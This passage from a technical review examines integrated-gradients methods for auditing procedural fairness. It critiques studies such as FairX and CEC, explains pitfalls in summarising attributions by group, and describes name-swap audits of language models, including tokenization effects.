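Popoola and Sheppard tested FairX on four datasets against five existing fairness methods and an ordinary network without fairness penalties, which is the most useful comparison. F1 measures predictive performance by combining precision and recall. The equalized odds gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

| Dataset | GCIG score, ordinary network | GCIG score, FairX | F1, ordinary → FairX | Equalized odds gap, ordinary → FairX |
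|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 |
| Adult Income | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 |

The penalty clearly reduces the quantity it penalises, with only a small drop in F1. But the experiment does not show that FairX removed double standards, because none of the datasets had a known double standard, and a model can reduce the penalised quantity by relying less on any feature whose average differs between groups.

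Popoola and Sheppard also compared the GCIG score with the equalized odds gap across 140 trained models. The correlation was weak (r = 0.244, or about 6% of the variance in GCIG scores). By dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.383 on German Credit to −0.117 on COMPAS. They conclude that outcome fairness and procedural fairness are partly distinct. GCIG does measure something other than equalized odds, but a measure of differences between group averages could also produce a weak correlation. The reported p-value of 0.0037 is probably too small because it was calculated as if the 140 models were independent, although many were trained on overlapping data.

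Some of the COMPAS scores are hard to reconcile. The network without penalties scored 0.193 in the main results but 0.030 in a separate experiment that added the penalties one at a time. The second score is lower than FairX's main score of 0.034. In the separate experiment, the equalized odds penalty alone raised the score to 0.034, the GCIG penalty alone lowered it to 0.028, and the two together lowered it to 0.023. Popoola and Sheppard take this as evidence that the penalties work better together. But the changes are small compared with the spread of 0.018 between folds for the network without penalties in the main results, so I would put little weight on them.

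The COMPAS models' F1 of 0.967 is also suspiciously high, since predictions of reoffending on this dataset are usually right about two-thirds of the time. This suggests that one of the inputs may have revealed the outcome. If so, the attributions would mostly describe that input.

### CEC's results

Popoola and Sheppard tested CEC on German Credit, Adult Income, a synthetic dataset and 2024 mortgage records collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). They used networks with two hidden layers, 32 integration steps and five-fold cross-validation.

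| Dataset | CEC score, ordinary network | CEC score, after CEC training | Share in regime B, ordinary | Share in regime B, after CEC training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| Adult Income | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| HMDA | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% |
| Synthetic | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% |

The synthetic data is the most informative because its design is known. It has 10,000 people, each with ten financial features, five proxies and five irrelevant features. The financial features do not depend on group, and the true outcome follows the same rule for everyone, based only on the financial features and noise, so a model can be accurate without a double standard. Yet the ordinary network scored 0.293, and the paper places 38.9% of people in the regime of hidden bias. Popoola and Sheppard attribute this to procedural bias embedded in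 the data, but the only group difference they describe is a shift in the proxies, which do not affect the outcome.

Imperfect matching could explain most of that score. If a linear model gives equal weight to ten independent, normally distributed features and there are about 2,000 candidates, a person's nearest match is typically around 1.7 standard deviations away, while a typical person is about 3.2 from the average. That would give a CEC score of very roughly 0.25 to 0.3 even with no group difference. Imperfect matching would also explain why training on the CEC penalty hardly lowered the score.

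By comparison, the model that used only job tenure for one group and only income for the other gets a CEC score of 0.23 for two people who are each one unit above the baseline on both features. A model with a complete double standard can therefore score lower than a network trained on data that contains no double standard.

On the real datasets, the matching leaves out important features. For German Credit, the listed matching features include loan amount, duration and age, but not savings, credit history or checking account status. For Adult Income, they include working hours and occupation but not education or marital status, so the procedure could match a married graduate with an unmarried person who left school early. If the model uses education, those two people would have different attributions under any formula. The results tables also don't show how close the matches were.

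The HMDA records show whether lenders approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. Matching on the outcome therefore means matching on past lending decisions, which may have been discriminatory.

Popoola and Sheppard report that some existing fairness methods made hidden bias worse. On German Credit, three of them put about 90% of people in regime B. One of these methods only adjusts each group's approval threshold after training, which leaves the logit unchanged. If the attributions explained the logit, this method should have the same CEC score as the network it started from. But on Adult Income it scored 0.602 and the ordinary network scored 0.478, so it is unclear what those attributions explain.

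The German Credit result is also weak evidence for the claim that consistent reasoning leads naturally to fair outcomes. Adding only the CEC penalty reduced the equalized odds gap to zero, with an F1 of 0.8235, but a model that approves everyone would get the same scores. Because 70% of the people in the dataset are good credit risks, such a model has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 1.4/1.7, or 0.8235. Its equalized odds gap is zero because it approves everyone in both groups. The penalty therefore most likely produced a model that approves everyone.

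The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. The text gives the HMDA score after CEC training as 0.26, but the table gives 0.159. The conclusion says that all six comparison methods left most people in regime B, but three of them left only about 40% there on the synthetic data. Popoola and Sheppard emphasise that no other method beat theirs on F1, equalized odds and CEC score at once. This must be true if their method has the lowest CEC score on every fold, and they acknowledge that their method has a structural advantage in this comparison.

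### Comparing the weights directly

Other designs avoid some of these problems. In *Explanation Difference*, Germino, Zhao and colleagues compare a person's attributions before and after changing only the protected attribute, then add up the absolute differences. They compute the attributions with a fast approximation to Shapley values instead of IG. With exact attributions and a fixed reference, a linear model with no group term would score zero, as it should. The method would also detect the lender that gives income twice as much weight for men. But, like the test that changes only coded sex, it misses a double standard that works only through proxies, such as z in the earlier example.

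An earlier metric from Wang, in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, tests whether the attributions for sets of similar people from the two groups have the same distribution. Because it compares sets instead of judging each pair separately, random differences between matched people matter less, but a systematic difference in an unmatched feature would still produce a gap between the distributions.

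For an audit that uses IG, a shared baseline is the better default, and the auditor should report the differences in logits without normalising them. Comparing the average gradients, which Captum can return, also helps. In the example of the man and woman who both earn $60,000, the average gradients are 0.02 and 0.015 per thousand dollars for every baseline in the table, including the one at which both income attributions are zero.

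Even these numbers understate the double standard, since the true weights are 0.02 and 0.01. The woman's path starts from a male baseline, so her average gradient partly reflects how the model treats men. An auditor can avoid this by giving each person a baseline with their own coded sex that is otherwise the same for everyone. The average gradients then match the true weights. Because the baselines differ only in the protected attribute, differences in average income between men and women cannot create a gap.

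## Summarising and comparing attributions by group

An audit of 10,000 applicants and 20 features produces 200,000 attributions. The auditor has to reduce them to a few numbers before comparing groups, and this step can create or hide a difference between the groups even if every attribution is correct.

### Signed means and absolute values

In one of the earlier studies to compare attributions by group, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, define the importance of feature i for the group with attribute A as

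gᵢ,ₐ = (1/Nₐ) × Σⱼ φᵢʲ

where Nₐ is the number of people in the group and φᵢʲ is the attribution to feature i for person j. They suggest that equal values across groups would indicate that the model uses the feature equally for each group.

Mean signed attributions can differ between groups even when a model has only one feature and treats it identically in both groups. Suppose a score rises by 1 for each thousand dollars of income, for everyone, and all applicants share a baseline of $50,000. A group with an average income of $50,000 has a mean attribution of 0, and a group with an average of $62,000 has a mean of 12.

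Signed means can also cancel, and taking absolute values prevents that but discards the direction.

| Income attributions of a group's two members | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| +5 and −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 and +5 | 5 | 5 |
| −5 and −5 | −5 | 5 |

Reporting both statistics distinguishes all four groups, but neither shows how evenly the attributions are spread within a group. If capital gains add 50 to one person's score in a group of 100 and nothing to anyone else's, the mean is 0.5, the same as in a group where they add 0.5 to everyone's.

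All ten machine-learning developers interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work. The paper compares this statistic with three others, using SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. In a model that predicts whether people earn at least $50,000 a year, capital gains had a higher mean absolute attribution than hours worked (0.73 versus 0.43) but were among the three most important features for fewer people (20% versus 34%). Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, the largest attribution minus the smallest, because of a few extreme values. The fourth statistic, the range without the top and bottom 5% of attributions, is less sensitive to such outliers.

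Seven of the developers later saw all four rankings side by side and became less certain about what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped.

### Ranks, shares and features with many columns

Meng and colleagues trained several networks to predict deaths in hospital from 43,005 intensive-care stays in Boston, with 164 features, and applied IG alongside other attribution methods. Because these methods produce numbers on different scales, the researchers took absolute values and converted the group averages to ranks. Ethnicity ranked higher for white patients than for other ethnic groups, gender ranked higher for men, and age ranked higher for patients aged 78 or over. Old age is a strong predictor of death, which easily explains the age result, but the researchers had no such explanation for ethnicity and left possible confounders to future work.

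The way ethnicity was coded may be part of the explanation. If software numbered the five categories alphabetically from 0, white patients would have the highest code, 4. The study drew IG's baseline values at random between 0 and 1, and IG multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so white patients would tend to get the largest attributions.

A feature's rank and its share of the total also depend on the other features. Suppose income has a mean absolute attribution of 2 in both groups, while years in the job has 1 in group A and 3 in group B. Income ranks first in group A, with 67% of the total, and second in group B, with 40%, although its own attribution is the same in both. Shares of a signed total are worse, because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If income adds 5 to a score and debt subtracts 4.9, the total is 0.1 and income's share of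 it is 5,000%.

Features that occupy several columns cause another problem. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a network on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city to predict what would happen at the next hearing. They used IG to compare types of input, not groups of defendants. The last column of this table divides their results by the number of columns each input occupies.

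| Input | Columns | IG magnitude | Magnitude per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' notes | 768 | 110.66 | 0.14 |
| Current charges | 192 | 41.97 | 0.22 |
| Defendant's race, gender and age | 32 | 3.60 | 0.11 |
| Number of prior cases | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Rosen and Culotta warn that the attribution magnitudes depend on the number of columns in each feature group. Dividing by that number moves prior cases from last place to first, but this ranking is no more authoritative than the original. When they removed the notes and retrained the network, its F1 fell by 0.038, compared with 0.003 when they removed the demographic data.

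When a feature such as race occupies several columns, an auditor should add up each person's signed attributions across those columns before taking the absolute value. If ten columns have attributions that alternate between +1 and −1, the feature's net contribution to that person's score is zero, but adding the absolute values gives 10.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing the groups' full distributions of attributions avoids having to choose an average. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) train a second model to predict people's group from their attributions. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the original model treats the groups equally. They use Shapley values, but the same test would work with IG.

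An example from Mougan and colleagues shows how demanding this test is. The model is f = x₁ + x₂ for everyone. In one group, x₁ averages 2 and x₂ averages −2, and in the other these averages are reversed. Both groups have exactly the same distribution of scores, but the model fails the test because their attributions differ. Mougan and colleagues regard this as unequal treatment. Under the definition of procedural fairness used here, the treatment is equal because the model applies the same weights to everyone. They also prove that a model can pass only if both groups have the same distribution of scores. A lender that used one formula for all applicants would therefore fail whenever one group's scores were higher.

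Wang's metric reduces this problem by comparing only similar people. It picks 50 people at random from each group and matches each one to their nearest neighbour in the other group, which gives 100 pairs. It then measures the distance between the two sets of attributions and repeats the measurement many times with the group labels shuffled. The final score is the p-value, the proportion of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the original. A value of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

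For models trained only on features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, the score was 0.943 on Adult Income and 1.000 on a Dutch census dataset. When there is no difference, an ordinary test would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values this high suggest that matching makes the two sets more alike than random samples would be, so the test could miss a mild double standard. On German Credit, even the model built to be fair had a rather low score. The test set has only 200 people, which probably makes close matches hard to find. A p-value also depends on both the size of a gap and the amount of data, so an auditor should report the distance as well.

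### Gaps that cancel in the output

If the groups share a baseline, completeness means that the gaps between their mean attributions add up to the gap between their mean logits. In the example from Mougan and colleagues, a shared baseline of 0 gives gaps of 4 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. These add up to zero, so the groups' mean scores are equal.

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, prove a similar result for networks whose last layer is linear, comparing people with the same true outcome. They measure cancellation with the ratio

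C = 1 − |gap in output| / (sum of |gaps in attribution|)

The ratio is 0 when every gap points the same way and 1 when they cancel completely, as in the example.

They trained 960 models to detect skin cancer or glaucoma from images. Some models had a penalty for unequal outputs, and others also had a penalty for unequal attributions. At the settings chosen for comparison, the ratio was 0.63 to 0.83 with only the output penalty and 0.29 to 0.46 with both. Adding the attribution penalty also lowered the equalized odds gap by 9% to 39%, while balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

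Part of the improvement in equalized odds may come from how the researchers chose settings. They used test data to pick the best of 25 settings for each combined method, but the best of only five for each output penalty alone.

The ratio is also hard to interpret here because the attributions are to the network's learned dimensions, not to input features. If a network rearranged the same information so that a single dimension carried the entire score, its outputs would be identical but its cancellation ratio would be zero. The ratio makes more sense for a credit model, because income and debt have fixed meanings. Even there, a high ratio may only mean that one group has higher incomes and larger debts. Özbulak and colleagues treat the ratio as a diagnostic, not as a measure of fairness.

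### Three causes of a gap

An attribution gap between groups can arise because the groups have different feature values, because they contain different proportions of people with each outcome, or because the model applies a double standard by weighting the feature differently for each group.

Groups can have different mean attributions because their outcome mixes differ. Suppose credit history has an average attribution of 10 among people who repay and −10 among people who default, in both groups. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other repay, the group means are 6 and 0. The outcome is not an input to the model, so this is a special case of different feature values, but an auditor can remove the effect by comparing the groups separately among repayers and among defaulters.

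Separating the effect of feature values from the effect of weighting is harder. Economists do this with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, the method used in the pay-gap studies described earlier. It multiplies the difference in average features by one group's weights and attributes the rest of the gap to weighting. For example, if men average $60,000 and women $50,000, the model that adds 0.02 to the logit per thousand dollars of income for men and 0.01 for women gives mean logits of 1.2 and 0.5, a gap of 0.7.

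| Weights used to value the income difference | Gap due to income | Gap due to weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Men's | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With more features, the choice of which group's weights to use can reverse the conclusion. Suppose men have $10,000 more income and $10,000 more debt on average. If the weights for women are 0.03 per thousand dollars of income and −0.01 per thousand dollars of debt, the differences in features favour men by 0.2. If the weights for men are 0.01 and −0.03, they favour women by 0.2.

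In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found such reversals when they compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care patients. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables. Many of these components were close to zero, and the reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2 subsets with linear regression and 19 with TabPFN. They recommend always reporting the results with each group as the reference.

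Those researchers had to estimate each group's weights from data on outcomes. If a model takes sex as an input, an auditor who has the model can instead compute the scores exactly, by setting everyone's coded sex to male and then to female. If the model does not take sex as an input, it scores men and women with the same formula, so the decomposition attributes the whole gap in scores to differences in feature values, including any part that comes from a double standard working through a proxy.

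The choice of baseline can also make a difference in the groups' feature values look like a difference in how the model weights those features. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows the same error in two other methods of dividing up a model's output. In one example, the formula is x₁ + x₂ for both groups, but their averages of x₁ differ. Functional ANOVA measures x₁ from each group's own average, so it reports a difference in how the formula treats x₁. IG makes the same error with group-specific baselines, as in GCIG. The paper proves that a decomposition avoids this error if it does not depend on the groups' data, which supports using one fixed baseline for everyone.

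### What matching and conditioning leave behind

Matching people on a feature, as CEC does with its pairs, removes gaps caused by differences in that feature if the matches are close, but not gaps caused by unmatched features. It also leaves out people without a close match, so if only 30% of a group has one, the result describes only that 30%.

If a model does not use sex and the auditor matches two people exactly on every feature the model does use, their attributions will be identical, whatever proxies the model relies on. Matching only on legitimate features, such as income and credit score, lets postcode differ within a pair, so a gap caused by postcode can appear.

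GCIG and CEC both condition on the true outcome, which removes the effect of different repayment rates, but the people who repaid can still differ between groups. If repayers average $50,000 in one group and $62,000 in the other, the gap of 12 remains.

*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) trained a network on retinal images from a dataset of 90,595 and compared five ethnic groups, conditioning on the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The disease was present in 16.5% of images from Asian patients and 45.5% of those from patients of Indian origin. The study used class-activation maps rather than IG. These maps highlight the image regions that influence a prediction. The study scaled each map to add up to one, averaged the maps within each group, and scored the similarity of the averages from 0 to 1.

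| Result | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diseased eyes detected | 0.54 (Caucasian) | 0.77 (Indian origin) |
| Map similarity, all grades | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Map similarity, grade 1 | 0.79 (Asian) | 0.87 (Latin American) |
| Map similarity, grade 2 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the network relies on broadly similar visual evidence across groups, even though it detects the disease much more often in some groups than in others. The similarity scores reported here come from Score-CAM, one of two methods the study uses to produce maps.

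That conclusion seems too strong. The analysis included only images that the network classified correctly, which excludes the missed cases behind the difference in detection. Averaging also hides a lot of variation, since the similarity between individual maps and their own group's average was only 0.53 to 0.57. Scaling the maps to add up to one also removes any difference in the strength of the evidence.

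Conditioning on an outcome also requires labels to mean the same thing in each group. Suppose a lender records a default after three missed payments in one group but after one in the other. The second group's defaulters would then include people who missed only one or two payments, and their finances are probably better. Comparing defaulters across groups would show a gap even if the model used the same formula for both groups. Labels can also be missing. Rosen and Culotta extracted court outcomes from clerks' notes by searching for set phrases, so any outcome that a clerk worded differently was counted as not having happened.

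In lending, nobody knows whether declined applicants would have repaid. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $30,000 and $90,000 in both groups, but a past lender approved one group above $40,000 and the other above $60,000, and everyone approved repaid. The known repayers then average $65,000 in the first group and $75,000 in the second. If a model adds 1 point to every applicant's score per thousand dollars of income, the average income attributions of these repayers differ by 10 points. Conditioning on repayment creates this gap, since the two groups have the same income distribution. Because IG doesn't need repayment labels, an auditor can also compute attributions for all applicants, including those declined, and report both comparisons.

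### Small groups and many features

The uncertainty in a group's mean attribution, or its standard error, is roughly the standard deviation of the group's attributions divided by the square root of the group's size. If the standard deviation is 10, a group of 2,500 has a standard error of 0.2, and a group of 25 has one of 2. The 95% interval for the gap between them is about ±4, and adding people to the large group would hardly narrow it. An observed gap of 3 could easily be chance.

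Small samples also inflate distances and sums of absolute gaps, because random errors cannot cancel. If the gap for each of 20 features has a standard error of 2 and there are no true gaps, the absolute gaps still add up to about 32 on average. This may explain part of the retinopathy result. Before wrong predictions were excluded, the test set had about 48 grade 1 images from Asian patients and about 870 from Latin American patients. The group with the fewest images also had the lowest similarity score, and the group with the most images had the highest. Shuffling the group labels, as Wang does, shows how large a distance to expect by chance.

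An auditor can estimate an interval for almost any of these summaries with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample from each group, of the same size as the original, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Recalculate the summary for both groups and record the gap.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Quintero and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions to estimate the uncertainty in their decompositions. If the comparison uses matched pairs, the auditor should repeat the matching in each resample, because one person can be the nearest match for several others. A bootstrap cannot make up for people missing from the data. If a group of 25 includes nobody with a previous bankruptcy, no resample of that group will include anyone with one.

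Testing many features makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent features, no true gaps and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which studied explanations written by language models, found 34 group disparities that remained significant after such a correction. It then assigned most of them to one of two causes, the protected attribute entering the explanation or the groups having different feature values. The correction deals only with chance, so a gap caused entirely by income differences between the groups will remain significant if the sample is large enough.

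### When retrained models disagree

Two networks trained on the same data can predict equally well and still give different attributions. If income and savings are closely correlated, one network may rely mostly on income and the other on savings. If the groups differ more in income than in savings, the gap between the groups' attributions will be larger for the network that relies on income.

Rosen and Culotta trained their network on five different subsets of the data, and some attributions varied widely. In predictions that a defendant would be in custody and absent from court, the attribution magnitude for prior charges averaged 18.5, with a standard deviation of 26.1. The test cases also varied between networks, so retraining may not explain all of the variation. Meng and colleagues used another attribution method, ArchDetect, and found more consistent results across different types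 of network, any two of which shared at least 40 of their 50 most important features. But that comparison covered all patients together, and networks with similar lists of important features overall can still differ in the gap between groups.

A gap in the attributions of the model a lender uses is a fact about that model, even if a retrained copy would not show it. To support a claim about the lender's data or training method, the auditor should train several copies from different random starting points and report how the gap varies among them. A bootstrap over applicants does not capture this variation because it keeps the model fixed.

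## Comparing groups in text and language models

A lender could give a language model the full text of an application, with the applicant's name at the top, and ask whether to approve it. IG needs inputs that can change gradually. Words can't, but language models convert them into numbers that can. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and IG can treat each of these numbers as a feature.

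An embedding often has thousands of dimensions, and the attribution to any one of them means little to a reader. The usual remedy is to add them up for each token:

Aₜ = Σⱼ (eₜⱼ − e′ₜⱼ) × gₜⱼ

In this formula, eₜⱼ is the value of dimension j for token t, e′ₜⱼ is the baseline's value, and gₜⱼ is the average gradient along the path. For example, if a token's embedding is (0.5, −1), the baseline is (0, 0) and the average gradients are 0.8 and 0.1, the two attributions are 0.4 and −0.1, and the token's attribution is their sum, 0.3. Reporting the length of the vector (0.4, −0.1) instead, which is 0.41, would hide whether the token counted for or against the applicant, because a length is never negative. Lengths also don't satisfy completeness.

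### Baselines for text

A zero baseline replaces every embedding with a vector of zeros, which normally matches no token. A padding baseline uses the token that fills out short texts to the length of longer ones. A mask baseline uses the token that replaces hidden words during the training of models such as BERT.

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) prefer the mask token to padding as a baseline because it gives an output closer to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. For a text of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have altered the padding embedding, while the mask token has replaced all kinds of words and so isn't biased towards any of them.

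Models that write text from left to right, such as GPT, usually have no mask token. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) compared zero and padding baselines on one such model, Gemma-2-2B. Integrated gradients identified the decisive part of the prompt better with the zero baseline in all six tasks. They also cite earlier work on BERT in which the mask token did best and the zero and padding baselines hardly differed, so the best choice seems to depend on the model.

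An average-embedding baseline may not resemble any real token, just as a mean baseline for tabular data may not resemble any real record. The average also depends on whether tokens are weighted equally or by how often they occur. To compare names, an auditor could average the embeddings of equal numbers of names from each group, so that neither group alone serves as the reference. This is simple only if every name is a single token.

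### Paths through real words

A language model has a limited number of token embeddings, and almost every point on a straight line between two of them corresponds to no token. The midpoint between the embeddings of a mask token and "Lakisha", for example, is a vector unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so the gradients there may provide little evidence of how the model treats real names.

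*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path through points close to real words, and reports better results than IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that these points can bunch together or stray far from both ends. Their uniform version works as follows:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the word.
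2. Near each point, find several real words and choose the one that needs the least adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust any dimension of that word's embedding that lies outside the range between the baseline and the original word.
4. Add up the gradients along the resulting path.

The third step means that the points are close to words but usually aren't words themselves.

In one test, Sinha Roy and Kundu masked the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and measured how much the prediction changed. On film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the change was 0.248 for IG, 0.301 for the discretized method and 0.389 for the uniform version. But the uniform version used a mask baseline and the discretized method used a padding baseline, so the path may not explain all of the difference between them. A test that masks words also favours a method that measures each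 word against a mask.

Neither method was accurate enough for comparing groups. The median completeness error ranged from 30% to 110% for the discretized method and from 15% to 31% for the uniform one. Both use different intermediate words for different names, which alone could create an attribution gap.

### A name-swap audit

Employers' treatment of names was a subject of research long before language models. In a 2004 experiment, otherwise comparable job applicants with White-associated names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-associated names. An auditor can run a similar test on a language model:

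1. Write a loan application and instruct the model to answer "approve" or "deny".
2. Insert a name and record the model's logit for each answer. The score is the "approve" logit minus the "deny" logit.
3. Repeat this with many names from each group, changing nothing else.
4. Compute IG for the score, and add up the attributions within each part of the application, such as the name, the income and the job history.

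Each answer should be a single token. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that representing the same string as two tokens instead of one reliably lowers its log-probability, so if "deny" is split into two tokens, the model could look more lenient than it is.

The scores alone show whether the name affects the decision, and an auditor can obtain them without IG. Attributions are useful for finding out whether the name changes how the model uses the rest of the application. In this made-up example, the model gives both applicants the same score:

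| Part of the application | Attribution with name A | Attribution with name B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Income | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Job history | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two applications state the same income, so a difference in earnings can't explain the gap of 0.4 in the income attributions. Two real people would usually match much less closely. But the names may still differ in more than the group they suggest, such as the age they suggest, how common they are and how many tokens they take up. Swapping names within one group shows how large a gap these other differences can produce.

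IG also requires access to the model's weights. A commercial service that returns only text doesn't provide gradients, so an auditor can compare its answers but not its attributions.

### Names that split into several tokens

Suppose one name is a single token with an attribution of 0.30, and another splits into three tokens with attributions of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06.

| Way of combining tokens | One-token name | Three-token name |
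|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Largest | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The three-token name looks slightly more important if the auditor adds the scores and less than half as important if the auditor averages them. The sum is the right measure of the name's total contribution because it preserves completeness. As with a feature that occupies several columns, the auditor should add the signed values before taking any absolute value.

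Even the sum doesn't make the two names fully comparable. A longer name needs a longer baseline, and the model's output for the baseline can change with its length. In Sinha Roy and Kundu's test, the output fell from 1.36 for one mask token to 0.48 for ten. If two applications both score 1.5 but their baselines score 0.2 and 0.1, their attributions must add up to 1.3 and 1.4 respectively. The 0.1 difference comes from the baselines, and the auditor can detect it by reporting the baseline scores.

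These problems affect some groups more than others. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. They then took 7,469 of the more common names that had reliable group data and counted how many were a single token in at least one tokenizer.

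| Group associated with the name | Single token in at least one tokenizer |
|---|---|
| White | 47.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 46.4% |
| Black | 17.6% |
| Male | 49.8% |
| Female | 25.7% |
| White male | 64.8% |
| Black female | 12.1% |

Differences in name length and frequency don't fully explain this. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were 58% lower for Black-associated names than for White-associated ones, and 53% lower for Hispanic-associated ones.

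Nayeem and Rafiei also looked for effects inside three models. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matched on group, frequency, length and other characteristics, and held back 100 pairs for the final test. They read off the probabilities of task-relevant adjectives partway through each model's layers. In the lending task, the models gave adjectives suggesting trustworthiness about 2 percentage points more probability, on average, for single-token names than for multi-token names, though one model, Ministral, showed the opposite pattern. The number of tokens may not be the cause, since the matching could not control for how often each model had seen a name in training.

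Tokenization does not explain every difference in how a model treats names. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers it chose for each of 686 names. These error patterns almost perfectly separated single-token Black female names from single-token White female names. They also separated names within the same group by number of tokens. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed similar but weaker results.

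An auditor should therefore compare names that have the same number of tokens. The counts have to come from the tokenizer of the model under audit, because they differ between models. "Nancy", for example, is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2. Using only one-token names would simplify the calculation but exclude most Black-associated names, and those that remain may be unrepresentative.

### How reliable IG is in language models

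The evidence for IG is mixed even on basic tests. Ye and colleagues gave six models worked examples, nearly all of which fitted two different rules. One example settled which rule was correct, and a good attribution method should score it highly. Among the gradient methods, IG was the least accurate in all six tasks, and the plain gradient usually did best. Gradient methods also generally did worse on larger models.

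They suggest that the path may be the cause, because a prompt partway to the baseline may no longer describe the same task. In a loan audit, the model might stop treating such a prompt as a request for a decision. An auditor could reduce this risk by keeping the instructions intact in the baseline, so that only the application changes along the path.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to IG. Ye and colleagues used IG to explain only the probability of the correct answer, but used the other methods to explain the difference between the correct and incorrect answers. They also kept Captum's default of 50 steps for IG, which may be too few for a language model.

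Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that IG reliably captured how much each example in a prompt influenced the prediction. Later examples generally received higher attributions, and methods that don't use gradients showed the same pattern, which suggests that the models did rely more on later examples.

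Sometimes a preference for certain positions or words seems to come from the attribution method rather than the model. To test for this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No position should have mattered more than another, so they checked where each method's highest attribution fell. They scored bias from 0, meaning the highest attributions were spread evenly over positions, to 1.

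| Method | Lowest position bias | Highest position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| IG | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| IG multiplied by the input | 0.09 | 0.34 |

IG was less biased towards particular positions than the plain gradient, but it was biased towards certain tokens. In one test with ModernBERT, it gave more weight to full stops than to commas. In a test on real text, Kamp and colleagues arranged three sentences, each describing a cause and effect, in every possible order. With BERT, IG had the strongest position bias of the six methods tested.

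Some of this bias may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels can still respond more strongly to some positions than others. But different methods gave different results for the same network, so the model can't be the only source.

In a name-swap audit, a three-token name pushes every later word two positions further than a one-token name does. Using names with the same number of tokens removes this difference. Placing the name at the start of some applications and the end of others would show how much the result depends on position.

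### Attributing a gap to neurons

Other researchers use IG to look for the parts of a model that produce a difference between groups. In *The Devil is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced Integrated Gap Gradients, which gives a score to each neuron, a unit inside the model whose activation is a single number. The model fills in a blank, as in "The gender of this lonely person is ___", and the method takes the gap between the probabilities of two groups. For a neuron with normal activation w, the score is

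w × ∫₀¹ ∂|P(d₁) − P(d₂)|/∂w dα

where d₁ and d₂ are the two groups, and the gradient is taken with the neuron's activation at αw.

Only one neuron changes along this path, so by completeness its score equals the normal gap minus the gap with that neuron switched off. Unsurprisingly, then, switching off high-scoring neurons narrowed the gap on similar prompts. In one case the gap fell by 23%, and doubling the neurons' activations widened it by 29%. Changing randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

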